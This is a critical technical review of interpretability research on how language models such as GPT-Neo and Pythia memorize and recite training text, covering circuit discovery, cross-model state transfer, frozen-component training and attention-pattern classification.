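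Testing every edge separately would take too long, so they estimated each edge's importance from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change. They multiplied the difference in the edge's value between the two texts by the output's sensitivity to that value, averaged over five points between the two inputs. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges, or circuit, that achieved at least 85% of the effect of switching every edge in the model, a share they call faithfulness. If the memorized token normally comes first in 97.35% of cases and switching every edge lowers that to 13.26%, a circuit that lowers it to 12.93% has a faithfulness of 1.00.

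The smallest circuit for starting recall had 141 of the model's edges (0.43%) and a faithfulness of 0.95. The smallest for sustaining it had 14 edges and a faithfulness of 0.98. Circuits of randomly chosen edges had a faithfulness close to zero.

Lasy and colleagues then tried each kind of circuit on the other task. The example above gives the figures for the 141-edge starting circuit on the sustaining task, where it worked perfectly by this measure. On the starting task, the sustaining circuits with 14, 78 and 141 edges reached a faithfulness of only 0.41, 0.59 and 0.73. Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits that start recall can also sustain it, but not the reverse.

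The difference is real but less clear-cut than that. On the starting task, the model initially scores the memorized token at 11.66 and the alternative it prefers at 13.02 on average. Switching the 14-edge sustaining circuit lowered the memorized token's score to 8.68, whereas a successful switch would have raised it to 13.74. The gap between the two tokens moved in the right direction only because the alternative's score fell further, to 7.70.

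The size of the starting circuit also depends on the measure. Its 141 edges are enough to shift the gap between the two tokens' scores, but the smallest circuit Lasy and colleagues found that raised the memorized token's own score had 1,923 edges, almost 14 times as many. They considered circuits of that size too noisy to test further.

The two tasks also differ in difficulty. The texts in a sustaining pair are identical except for the last token, which largely determines the next one. In one pair, "is a Pakistani field" leads to "hockey" and "is a Pakistani politician" leads to "who". A handful of edges that pass on the identity of the last word could be enough to separate these, even if they play no role in memorization. The starting pairs have different names and professions, and a circuit that can handle them may also handle the sustaining pairs because those are easier. The asymmetry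 would then reflect the difficulty of the pairs more than how recall works.

The model may not have memorized these passages either. The published pairs all come from short biographies of sportspeople, which follow a few fixed patterns. GPT-Neo 125M may have learned only those patterns, and there is no control model to rule this out. The state that makes the model predict the full stop comes from a text it hasn't memorized, so "starting recall" may only mean copying a preference for a common sentence ending.

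### Whether the circuits carry over to other text

Lasy and colleagues tested two of their circuits on sustaining pairs from three other parts of the Pile. They tried to suppress the memorized token by copying in states from the non-memorized branch, and to restore it by copying states in the other direction. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the memorized token ranked first.

| | GitHub code | Enron emails | Common Crawl |
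|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized branch, nothing replaced | 77.6 | 86.4 | 90.5 |
| Non-memorized branch, nothing replaced | 9.9 | 19.6 | 5.2 |
| Suppression with the 14-edge sustaining circuit | 10.2 | 20.5 | 4.5 |
| Suppression with the 141-edge starting circuit | 9.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Restoration with the 14-edge sustaining circuit | 31.5 | 22.8 | 23.8 |
| Restoration with the 141-edge starting circuit | 50.0 | 51.5 | 47.4 |

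Suppression worked on all three kinds of text, while restoration worked at most about half the time. Lasy and colleagues suggest that preventing recall is a general mechanism and that different kinds of text trigger recall in different ways.

Another explanation is that disrupting a prediction is easier than producing a particular one. When the 14-edge circuit was used to suppress memorized tokens in the Common Crawl text, the model switched to its usual alternative only 18% of the time and predicted some third token in more than three-quarters of cases. Any sufficiently disruptive change would score well on suppression, even if it affected nothing specific to memorization.

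As a last check, Lasy and colleagues replaced the circuits' values with zeros or averages, so that the result didn't depend on carefully matched pairs. The circuits did badly. With the sustaining circuit, the model almost never predicted either the memorized token or the alternative. Lasy and colleagues point out that zeros and averages are unlike anything the model normally processes, so this failure isn't decisive. But the matched pairs remain the only evidence for what the circuits do.

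They propose that a small circuit controls when the model uses memorized content, that the content is spread through the model, and that safeguards might work better if they targeted the circuit. The experiments suggest that a few edges can change which token the model predicts next, but they don't test how the content is stored, and the smallest circuits found may not be specific to recall.

### Memorized errors in models that know the rule

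In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied memorized wrong answers instead of memorized passages of text. They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks with known rules and made 5% of the training answers false. A model can't work out these false answers from the rule, so it has to memorize them.

For the addition task, a four-layer model was trained on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, including 2,000 with false totals that differed from the true ones in every digit. For the other task, an eight-layer model was trained on facts about fictional people and 6,400 questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", 320 of which had false answers. To answer this example correctly, the model has to find Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. Both models eventually reproduced nearly all the false answers in their training data, but still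 answered nearly all unseen questions correctly.

The addition model seems to have computed the true total even when it gave a false one. Du and colleagues converted the vectors between layers into predictions as if they had come from the top layer. One layer before the end, the prediction was the first digit of the true total in about half the cases and the first digit of the false total in about 10%. After the last layer, the true digit had disappeared and the prediction was the false one almost every time.

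They then looked for circuits using a simpler version of the gradient method that Lasy and colleagues used. The circuits for answering new questions overlapped substantially with those for producing memorized errors, and were often subsets of them. This held at faithfulness levels from 90% to 99%. These results suggest that the models memorized errors by adding to the circuits they already used for the rule.

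For addition, though, the subset finding is weak evidence because the circuit for memorized errors contained a very large share of the model's edges. A circuit with 80% of all edges will contain about 80% of any other circuit by chance.

Removing an intermediate result is a more direct test. In the relations task, the model has to identify Drew to work out the true answer, but it could memorize a false answer to the whole question without identifying him. Du and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the intermediate person in the residual stream, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new classifier was right less than 10% of the time. The removal made the memorized errors substantially less likely, especially at layer 2, but it reduced correct answers to new questions more.

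Part of the harm may instead occur because the model no longer recognizes the question, which it must do to recall a memorized answer. The intermediate person depends on the name and first relation in the question, so removing information about that person may also blur the name and relation. The two baselines were also mild, since each removed only one direction, while a classifier that tells 20 people apart can use many more.

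Switching off attention heads showed that the overlap was partial. In the addition model, two heads attend to the first digits of the numbers, and switching them off harmed correct addition much more than the memorized errors. Two other heads attend to the second digits. Switching these off harmed correct addition only mildly, but it harmed the memorized errors about as much as switching off the first-digit heads had. In the relations model, two heads attended to the first relation in the question. Switching off one did not fully break the model's reasoning, so Du and colleagues switched off both. A test that replaces one component at a time would have understated the importance of those heads.

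Memorization can be removed even when its circuits overlap with those of a general ability. Du and colleagues saved a copy of the addition model from early in training, when it could add but hadn't yet memorized the errors. The same neurons in the MLP layers behaved similarly in the early and final versions, except for small deviations at the memorized sums. For 3536 + 4028, whose true total is 7564, the most influential neuron had an activation of 2.07 in the early version and 0.18 in the final one, which answered 6108. When the researchers put the early version's activations into the higher MLP layers of the final model, the memorized errors largely disappeared, while performance on new sums barely changed.

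Memorized prose may behave differently. A false total is easy to find because it contradicts what the rest of the model computes, but most words in a memorized sentence are ones the model would predict without having memorized it. The fix also required a copy of the model from before it had memorized anything. For natural text, an early checkpoint would also lack much of the final model's general ability, so copying in its states would remove more than the memorized passage.

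## Moving internal states from a model that saw the text to one that did not

Researchers can find out how much of a memorized passage ordinary prediction could supply by giving the passage to the control model, which never trained on it. Huang and colleagues did this with 2,000 tokens that a treatment model had produced while reciting 120 memorized passages. The control model predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly.

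The share is probably higher for normal prose, because some of the 120 passages had shuffled tokens, whose order no model could predict. The figure also leaves out tokens that the control model ranked a close second.

For the other 75%, the difference must come from something the treatment model learned from the passage. Huang and colleagues looked for it by copying internal states from the treatment model into the control model.

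### How the transfer works

Both models process the same memorized prefix, and the treatment model's states at one layer are copied into the control model. The procedure is otherwise the same as for replacements inside one model. If the control model then predicts the memorized token, the copied states contained enough information for layers that never trained on the passage to produce that token. This test can therefore show that a state is sufficient for a prediction, whereas replacing states inside one model could show only that the state was necessary.

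The method assumes that a vector means much the same thing in both models. Huang and colleagues argue that this is likely, since the two models start from the same checkpoint and train on almost the same data. As a check, they copied the top-layer states into the control model, which then gave the memorized token 85% of the time.

That check is weaker than it looks, because after the top layer only the conversion into token scores remains, and the treatment model's vector already favours the memorized token. The 85% therefore shows that the two models do this last conversion in similar ways, but not that the control model's fifth layer can properly use a vector from the treatment model's fourth layer.

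A model given another model's states can also behave like neither of them. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped states between base models and copies further trained on example responses. On the study's measure, the base version of Apertus scored 0.43 and the further-trained version −0.04. When the base model received the other model's layer-12 states for the positions after the text, it scored −0.48, well below both. A control and treatment pair should be more alike than these models, but the same thing could happen on a smaller scale.

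### The reuse ratio

A successful transfer doesn't show which model's weights were responsible for the result. To separate the two models' contributions, Huang and colleagues tested one component of one layer at a time.

To test the MLP, the researchers took the layer's incoming vector and attention output from the treatment model and varied only the MLP's output. They measured how often the control model predicted the memorized token in each of these conditions:

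- *p*_none: the control model's MLP works from the control model's own input.
- *p*_in: the control model's MLP receives the treatment model's input but still uses its own weights.
- *p*_out: the MLP's output comes from the treatment model too.

The reuse ratio is then:

*R* = (*p*_in − *p*_none) / (*p*_out − *p*_none)

Suppose *p*_none is 10%, *p*_in is 40% and *p*_out is 60%. Copying the treatment model's MLP output raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, and giving the control model's MLP the right input raises it by 30 points. *R* is 30/50, or 60%, so an MLP that never trained on the passage achieves 60% of the effect. The other 40% depends on weights that differ between the models. The test for attention works the same way, with the roles of attention and the MLP swapped.

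The formula for *R* doesn't quite measure what Huang and colleagues describe, which is the share of successful interventions that still succeed with the control model's component. In the example, that share could be as high as 40/60, or 67%, because it includes the cases that succeed anyway. It could also be lower, because the formula doesn't account for whether the same tokens succeed in both conditions.

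The ratio becomes unreliable when the component adds little. If the three rates were 56%, 58% and 60%, *R* would be 50%, but it would rest on differences of only two and four points. Huang and colleagues say that *R* is meaningful only when the denominator is large enough. This problem is more likely in the upper layers, where the incoming vector may already contain the answer.

### Where the two models differ

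The main test used 12-layer Pythia 160M models that continued training from step 80,000. Each inserted passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples. For the first memorized token, *R* was above 50% in most attention and MLP layers, but only about 30% in MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4 (numbered from zero).

Huang and colleagues conclude that most components function similarly in both models and that the four with low ratios probably store memorized information. They add that even an *R* of 30% makes this information hard to isolate fully.

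The low ratios don't show that everything the model memorized is in those four places. If every component had an *R* of 100%, the control model should predict the memorized tokens without help, since each layer would pass the right input to the next. It got those tokens wrong, so its components must fall short somewhere, and moderate shortfalls in many layers could matter as much as large ones in a few.

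Huang and colleagues counted how often the control model produced the first one, two or four memorized tokens after a transfer. The success rate was almost zero for four tokens. They take this as further evidence that the memorized information is distributed across tokens.

Some of this decline is expected because each additional token is another chance for an error. If the control model had an independent 50% chance of getting each token right, it would get four in a row only 6% of the time. The researchers also copied states only at positions in the prefix. A transfer at the top layer therefore can't directly affect the second token, because no higher layer remains to carry the information to the next position.

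The transfer also does not copy the treatment model's weights. If the last few tokens trigger recall of the next one, the copied states might let the control model produce the first token, but it would lack the weights to retrieve the rest. The failure at four tokens is therefore evidence against a single state that holds the whole passage in a form the control model can read, but the passage could still be stored in the treatment model's weights.

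### Whether lower layers encode the suffix

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) write in *Guess or Recall?* that Huang and colleagues showed that triggers' representations in the lower layers "encode influential tokens in the suffix". This claim goes further than what Huang and colleagues measured. It also differs from their own account, which stresses the middle layers and describes the states there as abstract features rather than information about particular tokens.

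Two of their results could have suggested the claim. Some suffix tokens depended on prefix states at layer 4, and the reuse ratios were lowest in layers 1, 3 and 4. Neither result shows what the vectors contain. Given these results, a lower-layer vector at "Dursley" in the *Harry Potter* sentence could encode "thank" itself, or it could encode only which sentence this is, with a higher layer supplying "thank".

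A direct test would be to train a simple classifier to predict suffix tokens from the lower-layer vectors of trigger tokens, then try it on passages left out of its training. Many suffix tokens are predictable anyway, so the classifier would have to do better on the treatment model's vectors than on the control model's. Dentan and colleagues trained classifiers on attention weights, which show where heads attend but not what the vectors contain, so their experiments don't provide this evidence.

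The emphasis on middle-layer states is compatible with the low reuse ratios in lower layers. A lower layer could add the information that identifies the passage, and the middle layers could then combine it with other information and pass it on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, found a similar arrangement for instruction following. They compared a base model with a further-trained copy by moving the activations or weights of individual components from the copy into the base model. Their results suggest that the ability originates in lower-layer components, while attention heads in the middle layers gather and route the signal.

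Sun and colleagues warn that a component can look important in an activation test only because it passes on signals from elsewhere. The reuse ratio partly avoids this problem, since *p*_in and *p*_out compare different weights given the same input. But Huang and colleagues moved only states. A better test of whether the four low-ratio components store the passages would be to move their weights into the control model and check whether it begins to recite.

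### Memorizing with attention frozen

Another way to find out which components must change is to freeze some of them during training. Huang and colleagues continued training Pythia 160M in three ways. They updated only the MLP weights in the first, only the attention weights in the second, and all the weights in the third.

When a passage appeared once in every 50,000 examples, neither restricted model could memorize it. When it appeared once in every 10,000, the model with frozen attention memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the model with all its weights trainable. Huang and colleagues conclude that MLP layers are strictly necessary for verbatim memorization, but that the model can largely reuse the attention it has already learned if the passage appears often enough.

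The result for attention seems sound but limited. The failure at the lower frequency suggests that changing attention helps when the model sees a passage less often. Freezing attention may not explain all of the missing 20%. MLP weights make up only 35% of the model and attention weights 17%, so training the MLP layers alone also froze the other weights, which are nearly half of the model.

Attention patterns can still change when the attention weights are frozen. Each head computes where to attend from the residual stream, so changes in a lower MLP can alter the attention pattern in a higher layer. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) point this out about transformers in general in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* The frozen model's attention weights were learned from other text, but its attention patterns on the memorized passages could still have changed.

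The claim that MLP layers are strictly necessary is harder to defend. The attention-only model had half as many trainable weights as the MLP-only model, so it may have had too little capacity. Dong and colleagues ran a test that can account for this difference. They trained small transformers to memorize 262,144 random associations, each of which paired a key with one of 512 values and so took nine bits to store. They froze some components at their random starting values and divided the number of bits stored by the number of trainable weights.

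| What the researchers froze | Trainable weights | Associations memorized | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 |
| The attention weights that decide where heads attend | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 |
| The MLP layers | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 |

(The paper's running text swaps the last two values in the final column, but the accuracies and weight counts agree with the order given here.)

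Freezing the MLP layers reduced how much the model stored by much more than the loss of trainable weights would explain. But the model still memorized 19% of the associations, compared with about 0.2% for guessing. Training those layers therefore helped a lot but was not necessary for memorization.

Theoretical work also supports this. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, one attention layer can memorize a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to its number of heads. In *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024), transformers without MLP layers also memorized associations, and their accuracy rose linearly with the number of parameters.

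None of these results transfers directly to Pythia. Recalling a random association requires a single answer, while reciting a passage requires the model to keep predicting the right next token as the context grows. Dong and colleagues also froze untrained components, whereas the frozen attention in Pythia 160M had already been trained on a large amount of text.

### Attention to identify the passage, MLP layers to store it

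In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) suggest why existing attention weights can be enough to memorize new text. They propose that attention heads learn a general way of describing the text so far, while the MLP layers store individual sequences and use the description to find the right one.

Researchers trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, so the models had no grammar or familiar phrases to use. Partway through training, they replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model could memorize some of the new sequences after a single presentation. The models had apparently learned something about memorizing that didn't depend on the particular sequences.

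Most of the evidence on what each component does comes from models with one attention layer followed by an MLP. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 1,000 new sequences a model was processing. Its accuracy was above 80% from early in training when it used the attention output, but levelled off well below 50% and then declined when it used the MLP output. The researchers suggest that the MLP uses the sequence's identity to predict the next bit and then discards it.

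They also made copies of the models at regular intervals during training, froze the attention weights in each copy, and trained only the MLP on new sequences. The copies memorized the new sequences better when the classifier could identify sequences more easily from their attention output. When the researchers set the attention weights to zero from the start, the models failed to learn the sequences.

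In the most direct test of storage, Nguyen and colleagues combined two versions of one model. They took the attention weights from the end of training, when the model had forgotten the first set of sequences, and the MLP weights from just before the switch. Without further training, the combined model predicted the first set better than chance, so the old MLP weights must have retained some information about those sequences.

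This supports the proposed division of labour but doesn't prove that it is complete, since better than chance is a low standard. The combined model may have failed to recall some of the text because the attention heads stored part of the sequences, or because their output had changed so that the old MLP could no longer use it properly. The paper doesn't report results for the opposite combination, old attention with a new MLP, which would have helped to show how much the attention weights stored.

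The theory has a simple mathematical form. Let the sequence so far be a list of +1s and −1s, with ζᵢ as the *i*th. Each attention head takes a weighted average of these values, and together the heads produce a short vector *q* = Σ *A*ᵢζᵢ, with one number per head. The memory holds complete sequences, each with its own short vector *k*. It assigns stored sequence *μ* the probability

π_μ = exp(η *q*·*k*_μ) / Σ_ν exp(η *q*·*k*_ν)

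where the dot product measures how well the two vectors match, the sum runs over all stored sequences, and η sets how strongly the memory favours the best match. The probability that the next bit is +1 is the total probability of the stored sequences that have +1 at that point.

In an invented example, the memory holds three sequences, η is 1, and the match scores are 4, 2 and 1. The sequences then have probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the first and third continue with +1 and the second with −1, the model predicts +1 with a probability of about 89%.

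In this theory, only the content of the memory is specific to the data. The weights that produce the short vectors can work for any sequence, which would explain why a model gets faster at memorizing with practice. A model with more heads produces longer vectors, which can distinguish more sequences. Simulations of the theory reproduced the faster recovery after a switch to new data, and models with more heads recovered faster.

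But the simulated memory keeps whole sequences because Nguyen and colleagues built it that way. Its success shows that such a store could produce the effect, but doesn't show that an MLP contains one. Random bits also give the MLP layers nothing to do except memorize. In an ordinary language model, those layers must also help predict everything else, and this dual role is the most important issue for separating memorization from general ability.

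Evidence from ordinary text supports some of this account. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) simulated training updates for Pythia models of various sizes. They measured how closely the update from a passage matched the change that would reduce the model's loss on that passage. For memorized passages, the match was greatest in the MLP layers, where it was about twice as high as for non-memorized ones, and it was concentrated in the lower layers.

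However, when Eichin and colleagues set the most influential weights inside the layers to zero, most of which were in attention, recitation stopped. In models with up to one billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. MLP layers could still store the text. If attention supplies the information that identifies a passage, damaging it could stop the model from reciting text that is still intact elsewhere. But the model could also store part of the text in attention, so the experiment can't settle where the content is.

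### The effect of starting from one checkpoint

Huang and colleagues take the high reuse ratios as evidence that memorization is "fundamentally intertwined" with language modeling. One objection is that two models trained further from the same checkpoint will share most of their components almost by construction.

This objection is serious because the extra training was so small. By step 80,000, Pythia had processed about 168 billion tokens. The continued training drew on at most two million examples of 256 tokens each, or about 0.3% as many tokens. Most components had little opportunity to change, so they would probably function similarly in both models regardless of how the treatment model stored the passages.

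A dedicated store could therefore produce high ratios too. Training might write the passages into a few lower-layer components and leave the rest almost unchanged. *R* would then be close to 100% in most of the model and low in those few places. An *R* of 60% or 70% in most layers would instead suggest that the changes were spread widely. Most ratios could be above 50% in either case, so how far they fall below 100% is more informative than the fact that they are high.

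Researchers could interpret the ratios by comparing them with those for another kind of learning. For instance, they could train a treatment model on the meaning of a new word and measure *R* for predictions that depend on that meaning. If the ratios looked the same, they would reflect short continued training more than memorization.

Using two models trained separately from scratch would avoid the shared starting point, but their states wouldn't match directly, so researchers would have to fit a conversion from one model's vectors to the other's. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such conversions succeeded even between different model families. But a flexible enough conversion could learn which memorized token to produce, and researchers would then wrongly credit the control model with producing it.

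The objection doesn't affect the finding that the control model predicted a quarter of the memorized tokens. A shared checkpoint makes that comparison fairer, because the two models have nearly the same general ability. The objection also matters less for the frozen-attention result, because the model still memorized frequent passages when the researchers kept its attention weights fixed. These two results support the claim that recitation draws on general language ability better than the reuse ratios do. However, both come from short continued training. A model that first saw a passage early in training might store it differently, because it would have the rest of training to reorganize its weights.

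## Gradients and attention patterns on memorized text

Researchers can also study recall without changing the model. They run it on a passage and record its attention weights, or calculate how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the loss on that passage. Both measurements take little enough compute to repeat over thousands of passages, but they show only what correlates with recall, not what causes it. An attention head may behave differently on memorized passages because it helps the model reproduce them, or only because those passages contain more program code than others.

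### What a gradient attribution score measures

A gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if one weight increased slightly while all the others stayed the same. Stoehr and colleagues calculated gradients for GPT-Neo 125M on passages of 100 tokens, using the loss on the 50 suffix tokens:

*L* = −(1/50) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

They then reduced the gradients to one score for each component *c* of each layer *l*:

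score(*l*, *c*) = max |∂*L*/∂*w*|, taking the maximum over all weights *w* in that component

A component here is a single weight matrix. Each attention head has four. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what information it passes on. With 12 heads and two MLP matrices, each layer has 50 components, so the model has 600 scores.

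A high score means changing some weight in the component would quickly change how well the model predicts the passage. It doesn't mean the component stores the passage. The score also depends on a single weight, and a larger matrix is more likely to contain an extreme value.

Another drawback of using gradients to study memorization is that the signal gets weaker the more securely a model has memorized a passage. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score has a size of 1 − *p*. This is 0.8 when the probability is 20%, but only 0.01 when it is 99%.

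### Whether memorized text has larger gradients in lower layers

Stoehr and colleagues averaged the scores over 50 memorized and 50 non-memorized passages. Their paper seems to contain conflicting descriptions of the result. According to the abstract, gradients in the lower layers are larger for memorized passages than for non-memorized ones. But the caption of the main figure associates memorized passages with "lower absolute gradients in lower layers".

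The rest of the paper suggests how to reconcile the two. According to the text, gradients are larger overall for non-memorized passages, as one would expect from their lower probabilities. According to a caption in the appendix, memorized passages have less gradient overall but more of it in the lower layers. The conclusion likewise places more of the gradient in lower layers for memorized text and in higher layers for non-memorized text. So the difference is probably in how the gradient is distributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorized passages score 3 in the lower layers and 1 in the upper ones, while non-memorized passages score 4 and 8. The memorized passages have smaller gradients everywhere, as in the figure's caption, but three-quarters of their total is in the lower layers, compared with a third for the others. On this reading, the abstract's claim is true of the proportions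 but not of the absolute sizes.

The shift was gradual. Passages that the model could partly recite fell between the two groups, so the pattern doesn't depend on comparing the two extremes. But the shift could still have several causes, because partly memorized passages may also be intermediate in how predictable they are or how much code they contain.

One component, the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1, stood out. (Numbering starts from zero, so this is the third head in the second of 12 layers.) This matrix also had the highest score under a second objective, which raises the loss on a memorized passage and penalizes any change to the model's predictions on non-memorized ones.

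The second result probably adds little to the first. The penalty measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model. Before any weight has changed, the penalty is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and the objective's gradient comes entirely from the memorized passage. This is the ordinary gradient with its sign reversed, and the score ignores signs. If Stoehr and colleagues calculated these scores on the unaltered model, as they seem to have done, they measured nearly the same thing twice. They also used the objective to unlearn passages by changing only the weights with the highest gradients, which is a separate test of whether those weights matter.

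### The head that attends to rare tokens

Stoehr and colleagues found that head 2 had large gradients at "Subscribe", "Washington" and "email" in the *Time* newsletter form, while most other heads in the layer had large gradients at neighbouring tokens such as "of" and the full stop. When the model generated the first suffix token, head 2 also attended mainly to distinctive words in the prefix, and heads 3 to 11 attended to punctuation and common words.

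To test this more widely, they ranked the tokens in each passage from rarest to most frequent, using counts from all the passages, which contained 34,562 different tokens. They then added up each head's attention to each rank. For head 2, the correlation between attention and frequency was −0.97, the strongest of any head in the layer.

The −0.97 may partly reflect how tokens were ranked. Tokens with equal frequency shared a rank, so many passages had no tokens at the most frequent ranks. If the totals include those passages, attention at those ranks will look low for every head. The contrast between head 2 and the other heads is more reliable than the exact figure.

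The head's preference for rare tokens led Stoehr and colleagues to their lookup hypothesis, in which the signature of a passage is a "bag of its rare words". A bag ignores order, so if the hypothesis is right, the model should still recite a passage after someone replaces its common words or rearranges its rare ones. They didn't test this. The damage from replacing "email" fits the hypothesis, but the *Harry Potter* prompts fit it less well, since changing "proud" to "glad" stopped Pythia 6.9B from recalling the sentence even with the distinctive names in place.

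Stoehr and colleagues also calculated the correlation over every passage in their set, only about 3% of which the model had memorized. The correlation therefore describes how the head behaves on ordinary text, rather than on memorized text specifically.

A similar head exists in some translation models. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. They examined the encoder, which reads the English sentence and has six layers of eight heads each. To estimate each head's importance, they divided the score of the model's preferred output token among the components that contributed to it. In all four models they trained, one head in the first layer was far more important than the others in that layer, and it attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

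They measured this on sentences whose rarest word was outside the 500 most frequent. In the model trained on film subtitles, the head attended most to the rarest word in 66% of these sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In the models trained on the other dataset, the head attended most to one of the two rarest words in more than half of the sentences.

Voita and colleagues also trained the subtitle model further with a penalty on every active encoder head, so that it kept only the most useful ones. When 17 of the 48 heads remained, one still attended to rare words. But the heads that attended to adjacent words or followed grammatical relations were removed last.

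These models were translating new sentences, so the head can't have been there only to retrieve memorized passages. Rare words carry much of a sentence's meaning. A head that collects them early would help a translation model choose the right vocabulary and a language model predict what comes next in almost any text. The head in GPT-Neo may be doing the same general job, with recitation as one of several processes that use its output. If so, it is an example of the first kind of entanglement, in which a model processes memorized text with parts that it also uses for other text.

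The comparison is limited because a translation encoder can attend to words on both sides of a position, while GPT-Neo can attend only to earlier ones, and because two heads with similar attention may pass on different information. A direct test would be to switch off head 2 and measure the effect on both recitation and the prediction of ordinary text. If only recitation got worse, the head would matter mainly for memorization, whereas if both got worse, it would be a general component.

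Stoehr and colleagues came closest to this with an interchange intervention, which pointed to other components. In each of 50 passages, they found the prefix token whose replacement changed the output most, then moved internal states at that position between runs with the original and altered prefixes. They acknowledge the different result in their discussion of related work, although they say elsewhere that their methods point to similar components. The result doesn't rule out a role for head 2, because they moved states at only one position. But gradients and attention remain the main evidence for calling it a "memorization head".

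### Sorting memorized text by its attention patterns

Averaging over memorized passages can also mislead if models produce different kinds of memorized text in different ways. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) proposes three kinds, by analogy with human memory. A model recites text that its training data repeats many times, reconstructs text that follows a predictable template, and recollects other text that it has rarely seen.

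Dentan and colleagues tested whether these categories correspond to differences inside the model. They used 64-token passages from the Pile and counted a passage as memorized if a Pythia model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They then classified the memorized passages by the older scheme's rules. Passages with more than five copies in the training data counted as recited. Of the rest, those with a repeating or incrementing template counted as reconstructed, and the others as recollected.

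For each passage, an attention head produces a 64-by-64 grid in which each cell shows how much one token attends to another. A line break appears as a vertical bar because many later tokens attend to it, and a repeated phrase appears as a diagonal line because each token attends to its counterpart in the earlier copy. Dentan and colleagues therefore used convolutional neural networks, classifiers common in image recognition that can detect a pattern wherever it appears in an image. They combined the heads in each layer by taking their maximum or average, so a passage in Pythia 12B became an image with 36 channels, one per layer.

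The classifiers were small, with between about 155,000 and 326,000 trainable weights, and each trained for only three passes over 4,000 examples per category. Dentan and colleagues kept the training short so that a classifier would succeed only if the differences between categories were easy to detect.

Dentan and colleagues compared 54 candidate schemes, half with three categories and half with four. The schemes divided memorized passages by number of copies, whether they followed a template, whether they were program code, or combinations of these. For each scheme, they trained eight versions of the classifier on three sizes of Pythia, with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. They scored each category by F1, which combines the share of passages assigned to the category that belong there with the share of passages belonging there that the classifier found. They ranked each scheme by its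 lowest category score.

The table shows some of the results. Random guessing scores lower with four categories than with three, so the last column rescales the lowest F1 to put random guessing at 0 and perfect classification at 100.

| Categories | Lowest F1 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Non-memorized, guessed, recalled | 89.0 | 84 |
| Non-memorized, template, other memorized | 87.7 | 82 |
| Non-memorized, more than five copies, other memorized | 80.8 | 71 |
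| Non-memorized, 50 copies or fewer, code, other memorized | 72.8 | 64 |
| Non-memorized, recited, reconstructed, recollected | 64.7 | 53 |

Dentan and colleagues adopted the first scheme. A memorized passage counts as guessed if it follows a template or if its suffix repeats about half of its prefix, and as recalled otherwise. They measured repetition with Rouge-L and a related score for shared three-token sequences. This scheme also ranked highest for each of the three model sizes.

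Most of the improvement over the older scheme comes from ignoring the number of copies. The second scheme in the table keeps the older definition of a template and still scores 87.7. Its average F1 across the three categories is 90.7, slightly higher than the winning scheme's 89.9. So the evidence for separating templates from other memorized text is much stronger than the evidence for the new definition of guessing.

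### Whether text seen only a few times forms its own category

The older scheme did worst on recollected text. The classifiers labeled 67% of these passages correctly but misclassified 18% as reconstructed and 9% as recited. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorization after a few exposures has no distinct attention mechanism and may be an illusion. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that apparently rare sequences are often templates or variants of other texts.

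The confusion suggests that recollected text is a mixed category. But random guessing would be right only 25% of the time, so many of these passages do differ detectably from the others. Dentan and colleagues also overstate the similarity when they say that there is no meaningful difference between the attention weights of a random sequence and those of a software licence duplicated a thousand times. The third scheme in the table separates memorized passages by number of copies alone, and its lowest F1 was 80.8, so the classifiers evidently detected some difference. It may come from the kind of text, since memorized passages with few copies are more likely to be templates.

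A low F1 also can't show that a model uses the same mechanism for two kinds of text. The classifiers' only input was attention, with all the heads in each layer merged, so they could have missed a difference in the MLP layers or in a single head.

The rules for labeling a completion a "guess" measure how much the suffix resembles the prefix, not whether a model without the passage in its training data could have completed it. One published example is a list of file paths from the Kubernetes software project. Most of each path repeats the one before, but the name "core" near the end appears nowhere earlier in the passage, so the model had to get it from this file, from similar files or from its general knowledge of the project. Conversely, "thank you very much" would not count as guessed if none of those words appeared in the prefix, although many models could supply most of the phrase. Only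 a control model trained without these passages could show which of them the model really guessed.

### Lower layers for guessed text, upper layers for recalled text

Dentan and colleagues next applied a gradient method to the classifiers, rather than to the language model, to find which parts of the attention grids the classifiers had relied on. For each passage, they calculated how much each cell could raise the score of the correct category, subtracted the average for the other categories, and discarded negative values. They then multiplied the result by the attention weights and averaged it over all passages in the category.

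In Pythia 12B, the cells that identified guessed text were mostly in the lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 of 36. They formed diagonal lines over the prefix columns, as one would expect if suffix tokens attend to earlier copies of the same phrase. The most distinctive cells for recalled text were in the last layers, especially layer 36, just below the main diagonal. Each token there was attending to the few tokens immediately before it. For non-memorized text, the middle layers were the most distinctive.

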